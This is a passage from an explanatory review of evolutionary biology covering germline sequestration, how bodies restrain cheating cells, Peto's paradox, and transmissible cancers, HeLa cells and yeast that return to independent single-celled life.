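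This competition is between two fused colonies, so it does not show that a new mutant inside one body could do the same. In their 2022 review, Howe and colleagues found no other animal in which lineages parasitise a partner's reproduction after fusion. They also classify the blood-borne stem cells of colonial sea squirts as able to produce both soma and germline, whereas De Tomaso's transplant experiments indicate that the parasitic cells produce only germline.

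### Buss's theory and its difficulties

Leo Buss argued that early sequestration of the germline was itself a result of competition among cell lineages. In an ancient embryo, many cells might have been able to produce eggs or sperm. A mutation that made one lineage commit to the germline earlier would have secured that lineage a place in the next generation. Offspring that grew from it would have carried the mutation in every cell, so they too would have set their germline aside early. The mutation could have spread as long as it did not seriously harm development.

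Conflict has a different role in Michod's models, where genes that modify development spread along with the cooperation they protect. Michod (2022) counts a sequestered germline among the first true functions of the group as a whole. Early sequestration evolves in Michod's account because it benefits the organism, whereas in Buss's it begins as a success for one cell lineage.

Both versions work only if selfish mutants were common enough to matter, but Bourke argues that they were negligibly rare in the first small groups. The single-cell bottleneck further weakens the case for both, because it already separates selfish mutants from the cells they exploit.

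The distribution of early germlines among living animals is another difficulty. Howe and colleagues list only a few groups that have them, including vertebrates, molluscs, and the large group that contains insects and nematodes, so the common ancestor of all animals probably did not have one. If so, animals became individuals without early sequestration, although it may have helped some of them become more complex later. Howe and colleagues suggest that separate reproductive cells first evolved because division of labour made the organism more productive, and that selection against conflict may then have moved the separation to an earlier stage.

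### Keeping ordinary mutations out of eggs and sperm

Selfish mutations are rare, but mutations that damage a gene are common, and early sequestration may have evolved to limit how many damaging mutations offspring inherit. *Do plants have a segregated germline?* (Lanfear, 2018) describes three ways it could do so. A separate germline excludes mutations from highly active somatic cells, which probably mutate faster. Germline cells can also divide less often, which reduces copying errors, and can sit in parts of the body away from heat and ultraviolet light.

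*Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* (Vadlamudi and Aanen, 2025) describes a protected genome that conflict among cells cannot explain. Some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, have two kinds of nucleus. One is inactive and passes on the genes, while the other runs the cell and leaves no descendants. These ciliates keep a protected copy of their genome even though their bodies contain no other cells to compete with.

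The "dirty work" hypothesis applies similar reasoning to larger bodies. It proposes that somatic cells carry out the chemical work that damages DNA so that the reproductive lineage does not have to. In *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos predict that if the soma exists mainly to absorb mutations, selection should lead to DNA being copied much more carefully in the germline than in the soma. They cite evidence from the fungal group that includes mushrooms, in which the lineages that form spores mutate less than the surrounding tissue.

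Protection from mutation explains why the female germline is set aside early better than it explains why the male germline is. Even when the male germline is set aside early, sperm production requires continual cell division, and testes have a high metabolic rate, so many of a child's new mutations come from the father.

### Mitochondrial mutations

*Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation specific to eggs, because animals usually inherit mitochondria only from their mother. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and a cell contains many of them. Before dividing, the cell doubles its mitochondria, then distributes them at random between its two daughter cells. One daughter may therefore receive more mutant mitochondria than the other, and these differences grow with each division.

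Suppose that a cell has *M* mitochondria, that a share *p* of them are mutant, and that no new mutations arise. After *n* divisions, the variance in this share among the cell's descendants is

$$p(1-p)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2M-1}\right)^{n}\right]$$

If a cell starts with 50 mitochondria, 24 per cent of them mutant, the standard deviation of the mutant share among its descendants is about 7 percentage points after three divisions and 13 after ten. Eggs that form late therefore vary more, and some have very few mutations. Selection can favour offspring from those eggs. But late eggs also have more mutations on average, because every division adds copying errors.

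In simulated populations of 500 organisms, a gene that set germ cells aside after three divisions instead of ten spread more often than chance would predict when copying errors were frequent compared with background damage. Background damage accumulates whether or not cells divide. When copying errors were rare, forming eggs late worked better. In this model, an early germline was *less* likely to evolve in more complex bodies, which had eight tissues instead of one.

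The simulations used mutation rates much higher than most natural ones. But when the researchers extended the life cycle to 60 divisions, they found the same pattern at rates about a hundred times lower.

The model fits several differences between groups. Mitochondrial DNA changes slowly in plants, sponges and most corals, which form their eggs late, and quickly in active animals that set aside their germline early. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that copying errors became more frequent when animals began to move and hunt, because active tissues replace their mitochondria more often. They also point to tube anemones, which are related to corals but have unusually fast-changing mitochondrial DNA and larvae that already have gonads. But the comparison involves only a few large groups, which also differ in many other ways.

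### Plants without an early germline

According to the usual account, plants produce flowers from the same stem cells that produce stems and leaves. A mutation in a growing shoot can then reach the seeds, so selfish cell lineages should be able to pass into offspring for most of the plant's life. Yet some of the largest and longest-lived organisms are plants.

Buss attributed this to plants' rigid cell walls, which keep a parasitic lineage from travelling and so limit the harm it does. Lanfear adds that the walls also prevent plants from developing cancers that metastasise. Each branch also grows from one or a few stem cells, which tends to sort mutant and normal cells into different branches. The links between cells in snowflake yeast have a similar effect.

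Lanfear also questions whether plants really set their germline aside late. Reproductive cells become visibly different shortly before flowering, but their lineage could have separated from the rest much earlier. Many flowering plants have a small group of slowly dividing cells at the tip of each shoot, so the lineage leading to a seed may go through as few as 100 divisions per generation, even in a long-lived tree.

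In the small plant *Arabidopsis*, researchers used a dye that becomes visible only after a cell has divided. The dye soon appeared in most cells of the shoot tip, but in a few it appeared only around the time of flowering, which suggests that those cells had not divided until then. If these cells give rise only to reproductive tissue, *Arabidopsis* has an early germline after all. If they also produce leaves and stems, they are what Lanfear calls a "functional germline", which limits inherited mutations but does not exclude somatic lineages. Comparing mutations in leaves and pollen from several branches of one plant could distinguish the two. With an early germline, pollen from one branch would be more closely related to pollen from other branches than to the leaves beside it.

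These findings count against the mitochondrial model, which predicts that plants benefit from a late germline whose cells divide many times. Lanfear also objects that the model leaves out two sources of mutation. Plant mitochondrial genomes often undergo large rearrangements, and chloroplasts have their own DNA, which mutates faster than plant mitochondrial DNA. If it included both, the model might predict an early germline in plants.

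### A comparison across multicellular life

Early sequestration may also free the rest of the body to specialise. A tissue that might have to produce eggs or sperm must keep some cells that can form a whole organism. Once the germline is separate, somatic cells can lose that ability and develop in ways that would otherwise be impossible. Both this explanation and the conflict theory predict that organisms that set aside their germline early will be more complex.

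Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, tested this prediction on 129 lineages of obligately multicellular plants, animals, fungi and algae (the paper elsewhere gives 138 species). For each, they collected published estimates of the number of cells and cell types, then searched the literature for how the organism reproduces.

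They classified a germline as early if it separates before reproduction and no adult stem cell contributes to both germline and soma. They classified an organism as having a strict single-cell bottleneck if they found no record of it budding, splitting or regrowing from fragments. Related species tend to resemble one another because they share ancestors, so the researchers used statistical models that account for the evolutionary tree.

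Organisms that set aside their germline early had more cell types than others with the same number of cells (95 per cent interval: about 1.1 to 2.3 times as many). They did not have more cells. Without adjustment for the number of cells, the association with cell types was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

A strict single-cell bottleneck made no detectable difference to the number of cells or cell types, but it correlated strongly (0.74) with an early germline. Howe and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks might promote complexity indirectly, by making an early germline more likely to evolve. The body plan could also explain the association. An animal that buds needs versatile stem cells in any part that can become a new individual, and those cells prevent a strict division between germline and soma.

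Bottlenecks may still control cheats, even though the researchers found no effect. An occasional single-cell stage may be enough, and the researchers had little information on how often organisms that bud also reproduce through single cells. They may also have misclassified species that split so rarely that no one has reported it.

The result for early germlines depends almost entirely on animals. It held in an analysis of animals alone but disappeared when animals were excluded. Early germlines occurred in only five groups in the data: vertebrates and their closest relatives, molluscs, segmented worms, the group containing insects and nematodes, and some volvocine algae. In the reconstruction, they evolved once in animals, where they were later lost two or three times, and once separately in the algae. The algae showed no comparable rise in complexity afterwards.

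The association therefore rests largely on one evolutionary event, even though the study covers many species. Something else unique to animals could have produced both the early germlines and the extra cell types. The reconstruction does show early germlines evolving before the increases in cell types, as a causal explanation requires. Other studies, with more animal species, suggest that early germlines evolved several times among animals, and these separate origins would allow a better test.

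Even if an early germline does cause greater complexity, the comparison cannot show why. Howe and colleagues say the reason could be reduced conflict, greater freedom in development, or both. They propose looking for two further differences between species, though measuring these would not detect cheating directly. If conflict matters, organisms with late germlines should carry more harmful mutations, but the mutation-rate explanation predicts this too. If developmental freedom matters, the genes that control these organisms' early development should evolve more slowly.

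### Why an early germline does not prevent cancer

A mutation that makes an intestinal cell divide faster gives that cell the same advantage over its neighbours whether the germline was set aside weeks after fertilisation or never. Early sequestration determines only whether the mutation can be passed to offspring. It removes the long-term evolutionary benefit of cheating because it leaves somatic lineages with almost no reproductive value, but a tumour can grow without that benefit.

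Setting aside the germline early and resisting cancer do not consistently occur together. Humans set aside the germline early but often develop cancer. Planarian flatworms resist cancer even though they keep stem cells that can produce both soma and germline.

An early germline might even allow more cancer to evolve. Lanfear points out that it lets selection act separately on mutation rates in the germline and the soma. A plant with a high somatic mutation rate could then benefit, for instance by growing varied leaves that are harder for insects to attack, without passing the extra mutations to its seeds. In an animal, a higher somatic rate would make tumours more likely to start. Selection would still oppose the higher rate if cancer killed animals before they finished reproducing, but it would have much less effect on cancers that develop later in life.

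## How bodies restrain cells within one lifetime, and what makes going back hard

A body in which a mutation arises relies on restraints that act on its cells during its lifetime, because neither the single-cell bottleneck nor an early germline protects it. Selection among body cells requires mutations that make the cells differ, daughter cells that inherit the difference, and enough rounds of division for faster lineages to outgrow slower ones. Each restraint weakens at least one of these conditions.

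### Restraints inside a living body

Checkpoints reduce the number of mutants that arise. At these points in the division cycle, a cell with damaged DNA or wrongly attached chromosomes pauses, which leaves time for repair. If the damage is too severe, the cell may undergo apoptosis, a form of programmed death in which it breaks itself down. The protein encoded by the gene *TP53* helps trigger both responses.

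Signals from neighbouring cells can also start apoptosis. Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, class apoptosis as a cooperative trait because a dying cell gives up all further descendants.

The layout of a tissue can make most mutations short-lived. In the crypts of the intestinal lining, stem cells stay at the bottom while their descendants move upwards and drop off within about a week. A mutation in one of these departing cells usually disappears with it. Each crypt also has few stem cells, so chance often decides which lineage takes over, and a mutant with a small advantage may still die out. *The Field of Cell Competition Comes of Age* contrasts crypts with other epithelial tissues, where mutant clones become more diverse over time until one of them spreads.

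Most somatic cells can divide only a limited number of times, because telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten with each division. Human cells in culture usually stop after about 50 doublings. Without any deaths, 50 doublings would turn one cell into roughly a tonne of tissue, but the limit still restrains tumours because many of their cells die and the founding cell has already used up some of its divisions. As Nelson and Masel point out, the limit also creates a new way to cheat. Germline cells rebuild their telomeres with the enzyme telomerase, and a somatic cell that switches this enzyme on can outlast its neighbours.

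Healthy cells also remove abnormal neighbours, a process called cell competition. Researchers discovered it more than 40 years ago in the developing wings of fruit flies. Cells with a defect in their protein-making machinery could form a nearly normal fly on their own, but normal cells eliminated them when the two were mixed. According to *Cancer as a disease of old age*, normal cells in flies and mammals also eliminate some cells with overactive cancer-promoting pathways, although the abnormal cells can form tumours when no normal cells surround them. Immune cells kill abnormal cells too, often after detecting altered proteins on their surface.

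### A model of how restraints evolve

Restraints use energy and sometimes destroy useful cells, so they should evolve only where their benefits outweigh these losses. Michod and Roze's two-gene model, which can explain the spread of single-cell reproduction, also applies to these restraints. One of the genes determines whether a cell cooperates or defects. The model ignores mutations from defection back to cooperation, because a complex trait is much easier to break than to restore.

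The original version of the second gene, the modifier *m*, has no effect. The new version, *M*, might introduce policing, lower the mutation rate, set aside a germline, fix the adult size of the group or make defectors die more often.

Michod describes three possible outcomes. If the advantage of defecting is too large, cooperation disappears and only single cells remain. If it is smaller, cooperators and defectors coexist in loose groups without the modifier *M*, usually with few cooperators. If *M* then spreads to the whole population, cooperation can rise to a high level, and Michod counts the resulting groups as individual organisms. A population of defectors that all carry *M* is never stable.

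In the version that Michod published with Nedelcu and Roze in 2003, the number of offspring that a group without a germline produces is proportional to

$$W = k(1 + \beta f)$$

where *k* is the number of cells in the group, *f* is the share that cooperate, and *β* is the benefit of cooperation. In Michod's run with a 0.3 per cent mutation rate and defectors that divide 10 per cent faster, *β* is 30 and cooperators divide 40 times while the group develops. The table applies these values to a group that grows from one cooperator.

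| What the modifier changes | Share of defectors when the group reproduces |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Policing halves the defectors' advantage | 22% |
| Growth stops after 20 rounds of division | 12% |
| Policing removes the defectors' advantage | 11% |
| Mutation becomes ten times rarer | 6% |
| A separate germline divides only 5 times | 2% of germline cells |

Even perfect policing leaves some defectors, because cooperators keep mutating. When Michod introduced a germline modifier, it spread through the population, and cooperation rose from nearly zero to more than 90 per cent. The heritability of group fitness, or how closely offspring groups resemble their parent groups in fitness, rose from about 0.6 to almost 1.

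### What policing costs and when it spreads

In the model, policing cells spend time and energy monitoring others, so policing reduces the group's gain from cooperation (*β*) as well as the advantage of defecting. In bodies, policing can also damage healthy tissue, as when immune cells attack it in autoimmune disease.

Like the gene for single-cell reproduction, *M* spreads by hitchhiking with cooperative lineages. Mutation constantly turns cooperators into defectors, so these lineages can persist only if they do better on average. *M* increases with them, provided it makes them more productive.

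The largest burden policing can impose and still spread is easiest to calculate for groups that reproduce asexually. A lineage of cooperators continues only through cooperating offspring, whose number is proportional to the number of cooperating cells multiplied by (1 + *βf*). In this model, policing slows defectors without changing how many cooperating cells a group contains, so it spreads if it raises *βf*.

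With Michod's values, the benefit of cooperation (*β*) multiplied by the proportion of cooperating cells (*f*) is about 17.8 without policing. Policing that removes the defectors' whole advantage raises *f* from 0.59 to 0.89, so it increases *βf* even if it reduces *β* by almost a third, from 30 to just over 20. If the mutation rate is 100 times lower, defectors make up only 0.6 per cent of an unpoliced group, and policing increases *βf* only if it reduces *β* by less than about 0.5 per cent. Policing that greatly reduces *β* is therefore worthwhile only when defection is frequent. This supports Bourke's view that conflict became important only as bodies grew larger.

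Other modifiers have different drawbacks. Cells set aside as a germline do no somatic work, and a group that stops growing early may lose the advantages of being large. Michod and colleagues argue that the inability of *Volvox* somatic cells to divide solved the conflict among cells but limited what the lineage could evolve later.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Ben Kerr object that the model assumes groups can already leave offspring groups, which is part of what a theory of individuality should explain. Michod replies that before the modifier *M* appears, groups differ only in productivity, and that *M* creates a new level of reproduction by changing how groups develop. The reply only partly succeeds, because the model, from the start, samples cells from each adult group to found the next generation. The model therefore explains how offspring groups came to resemble their parents more closely,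 but not how groups began to reproduce.

### Why competition among cells both helps and harms

A body could avoid cheats if its cells never competed. Adult *Caenorhabditis elegans* worms come close, since only their germline cells still divide. Nelson and Masel note that tumours in these worms occur only in the germline. In adult fruit flies, where gut cells also divide, tumours occur in the gut. But cells that do not compete cannot replace their damaged neighbours. Nelson and Masel argue that every multicellular body faces this dilemma, which they call a double bind, and that ageing is therefore inevitable.

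Their model gives each cell two traits. Vigour, *v*, is how well the cell functions, and cooperation, *c*, is the share of its output that benefits the body. Most mutations and other inherited damage reduce one trait or the other. For a body of constant size, their version of the Price equation can be written as

$$\Delta\bar{v} = \frac{\alpha}{\bar{f}}\,\mathrm{cov}(v,f) - d_v \qquad\qquad \Delta\bar{c} = \frac{\alpha}{\bar{f}}\,\mathrm{cov}(c,f) - d_c$$

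Here *f* is a cell's ability to compete (not the share of cooperators, as above), *α* is the fraction of cells that compete, and *d* is the average loss from new damage. Vigorous cells compete well, so the first covariance is positive and competition can make up for lost vigour. Cooperative cells compete poorly, so the second covariance is negative and competition worsens the loss of cooperation. Vigour therefore declines when *α* is zero, and cooperation declines when *α* is above zero.

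Nelson and Masel expect the remaining uncooperative cells to tend to be vigorous, because cells that have lost only vigour soon disappear, while cells that have lost only cooperation multiply. If the least vigorous cells were also the least cooperative, competition could remove both faults at once and the argument would fail. The thymus, where immune cells mature, is a temporary exception, because fresh cells from the bone marrow displace older ones that have accumulated both kinds of damage for as long as the supply of fresh cells lasts.

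Michaels and Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, turned the dilemma into a model that they could solve exactly. Worn-out cells do not multiply, and uncooperative ones multiply faster than healthy ones. If *s* is the difference in growth rate between uncooperative and healthy cells, and *μ* is the rate at which cells lose cooperation, the time until half the cells are uncooperative is

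$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(2 + s/\mu)}{s + \mu}$$

The table uses the parameter values from their main example, in which cells lose vigour 100 times as often as they lose cooperation, and varies only the strength of competition.

| Strength of competition | Share of vigorous cells in the long run | Time steps until half the cells are uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69,000 |
| 0.002 | 29% | 6,800 |
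| 0.004 | 64% | 4,000 |
| 0.008 | 82% | 2,300 |

An intermediate level of competition between cells keeps the body in good condition longest, and the best level is lower when cooperating puts a cell at a greater disadvantage. At a competition strength of 0.004, making cancerous mutations ten times rarer extends the time the body stays in good condition from about 4,000 steps to only 5,900, because the few mutants that arise still multiply exponentially.

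### Is the decline really inevitable?

The ageing researcher Josh Mitteldorf rejected the claim soon after publication. Mitteldorf (2017, *In the press this week*) argues that a mathematical model can show that something is possible but never that it is impossible, because its assumptions may not hold in nature. He also denies that somatic mutations contribute much to human ageing, which he attributes instead to processes such as inflammation, loss of insulin sensitivity and shrinkage of the thymus.

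His best counterexamples are organisms that seem not to age, including trees and molluscs whose risk of death falls for years as they grow. He puts the age of Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens in Utah, at 80,000 years, and concludes that any inevitable decline must take longer than that.

Nelson and Masel had already conceded most of this last point. Their model predicts the direction of change but not its speed, and they accept that restraints might slow ageing to negligible rates and that growth can lower the risk of death for a time. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with Pando and with the planarian flatworms that laboratories have propagated by splitting for decades. But it is also hard to test, and a decline that takes longer than any observed lifetime has little practical importance.

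Researchers can test the trade-off between removing worn-out cells and favouring cheats by changing how strongly cells compete. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that in flies, disrupting cell competition causes premature ageing, while strengthening it extends life. This supports the idea that competition removes worn-out cells. If competition also favours cheats, strengthening it should eventually produce more tumours.

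Nelson and Masel suggest that lineages can persist even if every body declines, because they pass through a single-cell stage. This stage exposes uncooperative cells to selection among organisms. It also allows selection among eggs, sperm or other single cells to remove those that have lost vigour.

### Peto's paradox

If restraints evolve in response to the risk of cancer, larger and longer-lived animals should have stronger ones, because they have more cells and more time for mutations to accumulate. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that cancer rates seem to fit this prediction. Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) explain in *Peto's Paradox* that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species have broadly similar risks of cancer. Biologists call this mismatch Peto's paradox.

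A simple calculation shows the size of the mismatch. Suppose that each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming cancerous during a given period. An animal with *C* cells then develops cancer with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{C}$$

The risk of cancer is 1 per cent for 10,000 cells, 63 per cent for a million and 95 per cent for three million. Lifespan should matter even more. Many cancers require five or six mutations, so Peto approximated risk as proportional to body size multiplied by the sixth power of lifespan, a formula that Lynch (2025) discusses in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. Under this formula, doubling an animal's lifespan would raise its risk 64-fold, and a human's risk should be about 700 billion times a mouse's if their cells were equally well protected.

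Within a species, cancer risk does rise with body size, as expected. Taller people and larger dogs get more cancer. Individuals of one species share much the same defences, whereas separate species have had time to evolve different ones.

### What comparisons between species have found

Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem results for 11,840 animals. The share of deaths involving cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 per cent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Body mass explained only 0.78 per cent of the variation between species, and adult life expectancy explained 2.94 per cent. For mammals with the same life expectancy, their model estimated the risk at 3.8 per cent for a body mass of 1 kilogram and 2.9 per cent for about a tonne, a difference that was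 not statistically significant.

Two larger surveys of vertebrates found that tumours became more common with body size. Compton, Mellon and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, analysed 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Tumours in general were more common in heavier species. Malignant tumours were also more common in heavier species, but only when the researchers adjusted for gestation time, because species with longer pregnancies had less cancer.

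Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared 263 species and found more malignant tumours in larger species in all four groups they studied. Their estimate for birds and mammals implies that a species 1,000 times as heavy as another has about 2.4 times as much malignancy (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 4.6). They concluded that the paradox is false. Longevity had no significant effect, although they had lifespan data for fewer species.

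The studies differ partly because they measured different things. Vincze and colleagues counted only tumours that had contributed to an animal's death, while Butler and colleagues counted malignant tumours found after death. They also used different statistical methods. Vincze and colleagues analysed the proportion of animals with cancer in each species. Lynch considers their method unsuitable because it assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, whereas cancer is so rare in many species that the proportions cluster near zero. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of tumours and accounted for how many animals had been examined.

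Even if the newer method is better, most of the paradox remains. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, points out that Butler and colleagues found cancer prevalence rising only from about 2.5 to 7 per cent as body mass increases about 3,000-fold. If every cell carried the same risk, nearly all of the largest animals would get cancer. Peto asked why the increase is so small, so finding a small increase does not answer his question. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether "paradox" means no increase at all or an increase far smaller than expected.

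### Have larger animals evolved stronger restraints?

A weak relationship between size and cancer does not by itself show that selection strengthened the restraints, because large animals also have slower metabolisms. The review *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* notes that metabolic rate rises with roughly the three-quarter power of mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about a tenth as much energy per gram. Its cells may therefore suffer less DNA damage each year. But if it also lives ten times as long, the damage per cell over a lifetime is about the same, and its slower metabolism does not explain why having far more cells doesn't lead to much more cancer.

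Butler and colleagues found more direct evidence of evolved defences. They estimated how much rapid change in body size had occurred along each species' line of descent. Birds and mammals with more such change had less malignancy than expected for their present size. This is consistent with the idea that selection for a larger body also favoured tighter control of cell growth, although comparing species cannot identify the controls.

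The best-known candidate is in elephants, which inherit about 20 copies of *TP53* from each parent, whereas humans inherit one. Most of the extra copies are shortened, and some may not work, but they could make damaged cells more likely to stop dividing or die. Lynch gives a cancer prevalence of about 4.5 per cent for both elephants and their relatives the rock hyraxes, although an elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax.

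Extra copies of *TP53* are only one way to restrain cells. Naked mole rats have an unusually sensitive CDKN2A pathway, which is another control on cell division. Simons notes that long-lived bats seem to have few such barriers within their cells, so other defences presumably protect them. These differences suggest that restraints evolved separately in different lineages. If so, we should not expect all large or long-lived animals to share a single mechanism.

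### Ratchets that make single life harder

Restraints such as apoptosis and immune attack act on cells inside the body. Even if a cell escapes them, traits that evolved for group life can prevent it from surviving on its own. The evolutionary biologists Eric Libby, William Ratcliff and colleagues call a trait a ratchet if it helps cells in a group but harms them when they live alone. A ratchet can spread simply because it makes groups more successful, so it need not evolve as a defence against cheats.

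Programmed cell death in snowflake yeast is an example. When a cell in a cluster dies, the branch beyond it can break off more easily, so a higher death rate can help a large cluster release more offspring. These offspring are smaller and grow faster because food reaches a larger share of their cells. A yeast cell living alone gains nothing by dying. If the trait kills 2 per cent of cells in each round of division, a single-celled lineage with it will be half the size of one without it after about 34 rounds.

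If a mutation allows the cells of a cluster to separate again, they still have the higher death rate, so they compete poorly with ordinary single cells. To do as well as its competitors, the lineage needs a second mutation that removes the death trait. If each mutation occurs in one cell in a million, both occur together in only one in a trillion. The lineage can also acquire them one after the other, but only if it survives long enough between the two. Every further trait of this kind adds another obstacle. A return is still possible after a few ratchets, and some snowflake yeast have gone back to single-celled life in the laboratory.

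Division of labour has the same effect, because specialised germ and somatic cells depend on each other. Animal cells have accumulated such dependencies for more than 600 million years. They need oxygen and food from the blood, a narrow range of salt concentrations and, in mammals and birds, a steady temperature.

Mutations that disable apoptosis or restore telomeres remove restraints on a tumour cell, but they do not enable it to find food or survive in pond water. Selection within the tumour cannot favour those abilities unless they also help the cell multiply inside the body.

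## Do cancers ever become independent individuals?

To complete the reversal, cancer cells would have to survive, reproduce and evolve without the body that produced them, though they could still depend on other bodies. A malaria parasite cannot complete its life cycle outside its hosts, but it is still an evolutionary individual because its lineage passes from host to host and selection acts on heritable differences among parasites. A cancer could qualify in the same way if its lineage outlived the animal in which it arose.

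### The dog tumour

The canine transmissible venereal tumour grows mainly on the genitals of dogs and spreads during mating, when living cancer cells pass from one dog to another and grow into a new tumour. According to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, a researcher first transplanted the tumour between dogs in 1876, but this did not rule out a virus that turned each dog's own cells cancerous. Later studies found the same piece of DNA inserted in front of the growth-promoting gene *c-myc* in every case. This and other genetic evidence showed that all the tumours descend from the cells of one dog.

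That dog lived about 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. An earlier estimate was about 11,000 years ago. *The changing global distribution and prevalence of canine transmissible venereal tumour* describes the tumour's cells as the oldest known lineage of mammalian body cells. The tumour now occurs in at least 90 countries. Most of this spread is recent, because its populations around the world separated only within the last few hundred years.

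Most infected dogs survive. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reports that the tumour usually grows for one to three months and then stops growing, shrinks, or does both in turn. It rarely kills adult dogs with healthy immune systems. Selection may have favoured mild tumours, because a dog that stays healthy can mate more often and infect more partners. But selection would also have favoured dogs that could control the tumour, so the mildness of the disease today does not show how much the tumour and the dogs have each changed.

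The tumour's cells reproduce without sex, so harmful mutations tend to build up in their mitochondrial DNA. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* compared 449 complete mitochondrial genomes from tumours around the world and found that the cancer had acquired mitochondria from its hosts at least five times. Selection has since kept harmful mutations from building up in this acquired DNA. The lineage may therefore need hosts for occasional working mitochondria as well as for food and oxygen.

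There is less evidence that the dog tumour is still gaining new abilities. In 2019, Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared the protein-coding DNA of 546 dog tumours and found little sign that selection was still favouring new mutations. Most of the changes seemed to have spread by chance. The dog tumour meets the standard because it survives, reproduces and evolves without the dog it came from. But it has not become noticeably more complex in thousands of years of independence.

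### Tumours of Tasmanian devils and bivalves

Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers that arose separately. Both grow mainly on the face and spread when devils bite each other. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* analysed 78 genomes of the first tumour and 41 of the second, and dated their origins to about 1986 and 2011. The samples of the first came from 38 locations, while the second was known only from one peninsula.

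Both cancers usually kill their host, but the lineage survives if the host bites another devil before it dies. The genome study found several mutations that selection may have favoured, none shared by both cancers. It also found that a bite can pass on a genetically mixed group of cancer cells. A new tumour therefore does not always go through a single-cell bottleneck, and competition among cell lineages can continue from one devil to the next.

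Devil tumours also have to survive in animals whose immune systems should recognise them as foreign. Hannah Siddle and colleagues showed in 2013 that cells of the first tumour make very few of the surface molecules that display protein fragments to immune cells. The cells still have the genes for these molecules but have switched them off, so even this important adaptation did not require a new structure.

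In several species of marine bivalves, a form of leukaemia spreads through sea water. *Open questions* explains that the animals pick up the cancer cells as they filter water for food, and that in one case the cells came from a different species. Samuel Hart, Michael Metzger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the lineage in soft-shell clams is more than 200 years old. These leukaemias come closest of the natural cancers to living independently, because their cells survive outside any animal long enough to reach a new one. But the cells are not known to feed or divide in sea water, which is much harder than surviving there.

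### HeLa cells

HeLa cells can multiply without an animal host, as long as people look after them. They descend from a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour, which doctors took in 1951 without her knowledge. She died that year, but laboratories around the world still grow the cells. Most cancer cells cannot live this way. Lean and Plutynski note that researchers took decades to find a cancer cell line that could grow indefinitely in culture.

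In 1991, the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed classifying HeLa cells as a new microbial species, *Helacyton gartleri*. They argued that the cells have different chromosomes from humans, live in a different environment, and can persist and spread where people don't want them. HeLa cells have repeatedly contaminated cultures of other human cells and outgrown them.

Few biologists adopted the name. Much of the argument would apply to other long-lived cancer cell lines, so accepting it could mean classifying many of them as species. HeLa cells also vary a great deal. When Yansheng Liu and colleagues compared samples from 13 laboratories in 2019, they found large differences in gene copy number and gene activity, and one line kept changing as they grew it.

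This variation makes HeLa harder to define as a species, but it supports treating the cells as evolving individuals. They divide and pass on their differences, and faster-growing cells can replace slower ones in a dish. They still need a warm, sterile nutrient solution that people regularly renew. Some crops also cannot reproduce without people, so this dependence does not rule out HeLa cells as individuals. However, they now depend on a laboratory instead of a body, and have not returned to living freely as their distant ancestors did.

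### Yeast that returned to single life

Snowflake yeast has returned to single-celled life. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018), in *The Cost of Being Big*, started with five multicellular strains that had evolved under selection for fast settling, then removed that selection. Every day, they transferred some of the yeast to fresh agar plates, where cells stay near where they land, and some to fresh liquid, where cells mix freely.

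On the plates, single cells dominated most lines after only four days and still did after 17. When the researchers isolated the single cells from day 17, their descendants stayed single. In liquid, the clusters became smaller, but the yeast was still mostly multicellular after 30 days.

Competition for food explains the difference. On plates, clusters and single cells grew at about the same rate, but all the cells of a cluster land in one place and compete for the same food. Clusters of the strain the researchers used in their simulations averaged 146 cells, so 25,000 cells in clusters reach only about 170 places, while the same number of single cells can reach thousands. When the researchers grew clusters together with their single-celled ancestor, the clusters' fitness was about 20 per cent lower than the ancestor's on plates and 10 per cent lower in liquid.

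In liquid, clusters are at a disadvantage because the cells deep inside them lack space and nutrients. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano illustrate this by treating a cluster as a sphere in which only the outer 7.5 micrometres grows. About 88 per cent of a sphere with a radius of 15 micrometres is then growing, but only 58 per cent of one with a radius of 30. In clusters with a radius of 7.5 micrometres or less, every cell can grow. Selection in liquid therefore makes clusters smaller but only weakly favours separating the last few cells.

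*Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolution reversals to unicellularity* reports later experiments in which all the lines returned to single cells, and adding selection for multicellularity barely slowed the return. *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast* describes how researchers also reversed clumping in another yeast strain by repeatedly letting the larger clumps settle for 45 minutes and keeping the cells still floating.

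Unlike a tumour, the yeast had few ratchets to undo, because its ancestors had lived alone only a few hundred generations earlier and every cell could still feed itself. Single yeast cells could also found the next generation, so mutations for living alone could spread through the population. A cell that leaves a patient's tumour only reaches another part of the same body. Cheating did not drive the yeast's return to living alone, whereas a tumour cell multiplies at the expense of cells that still cooperate.

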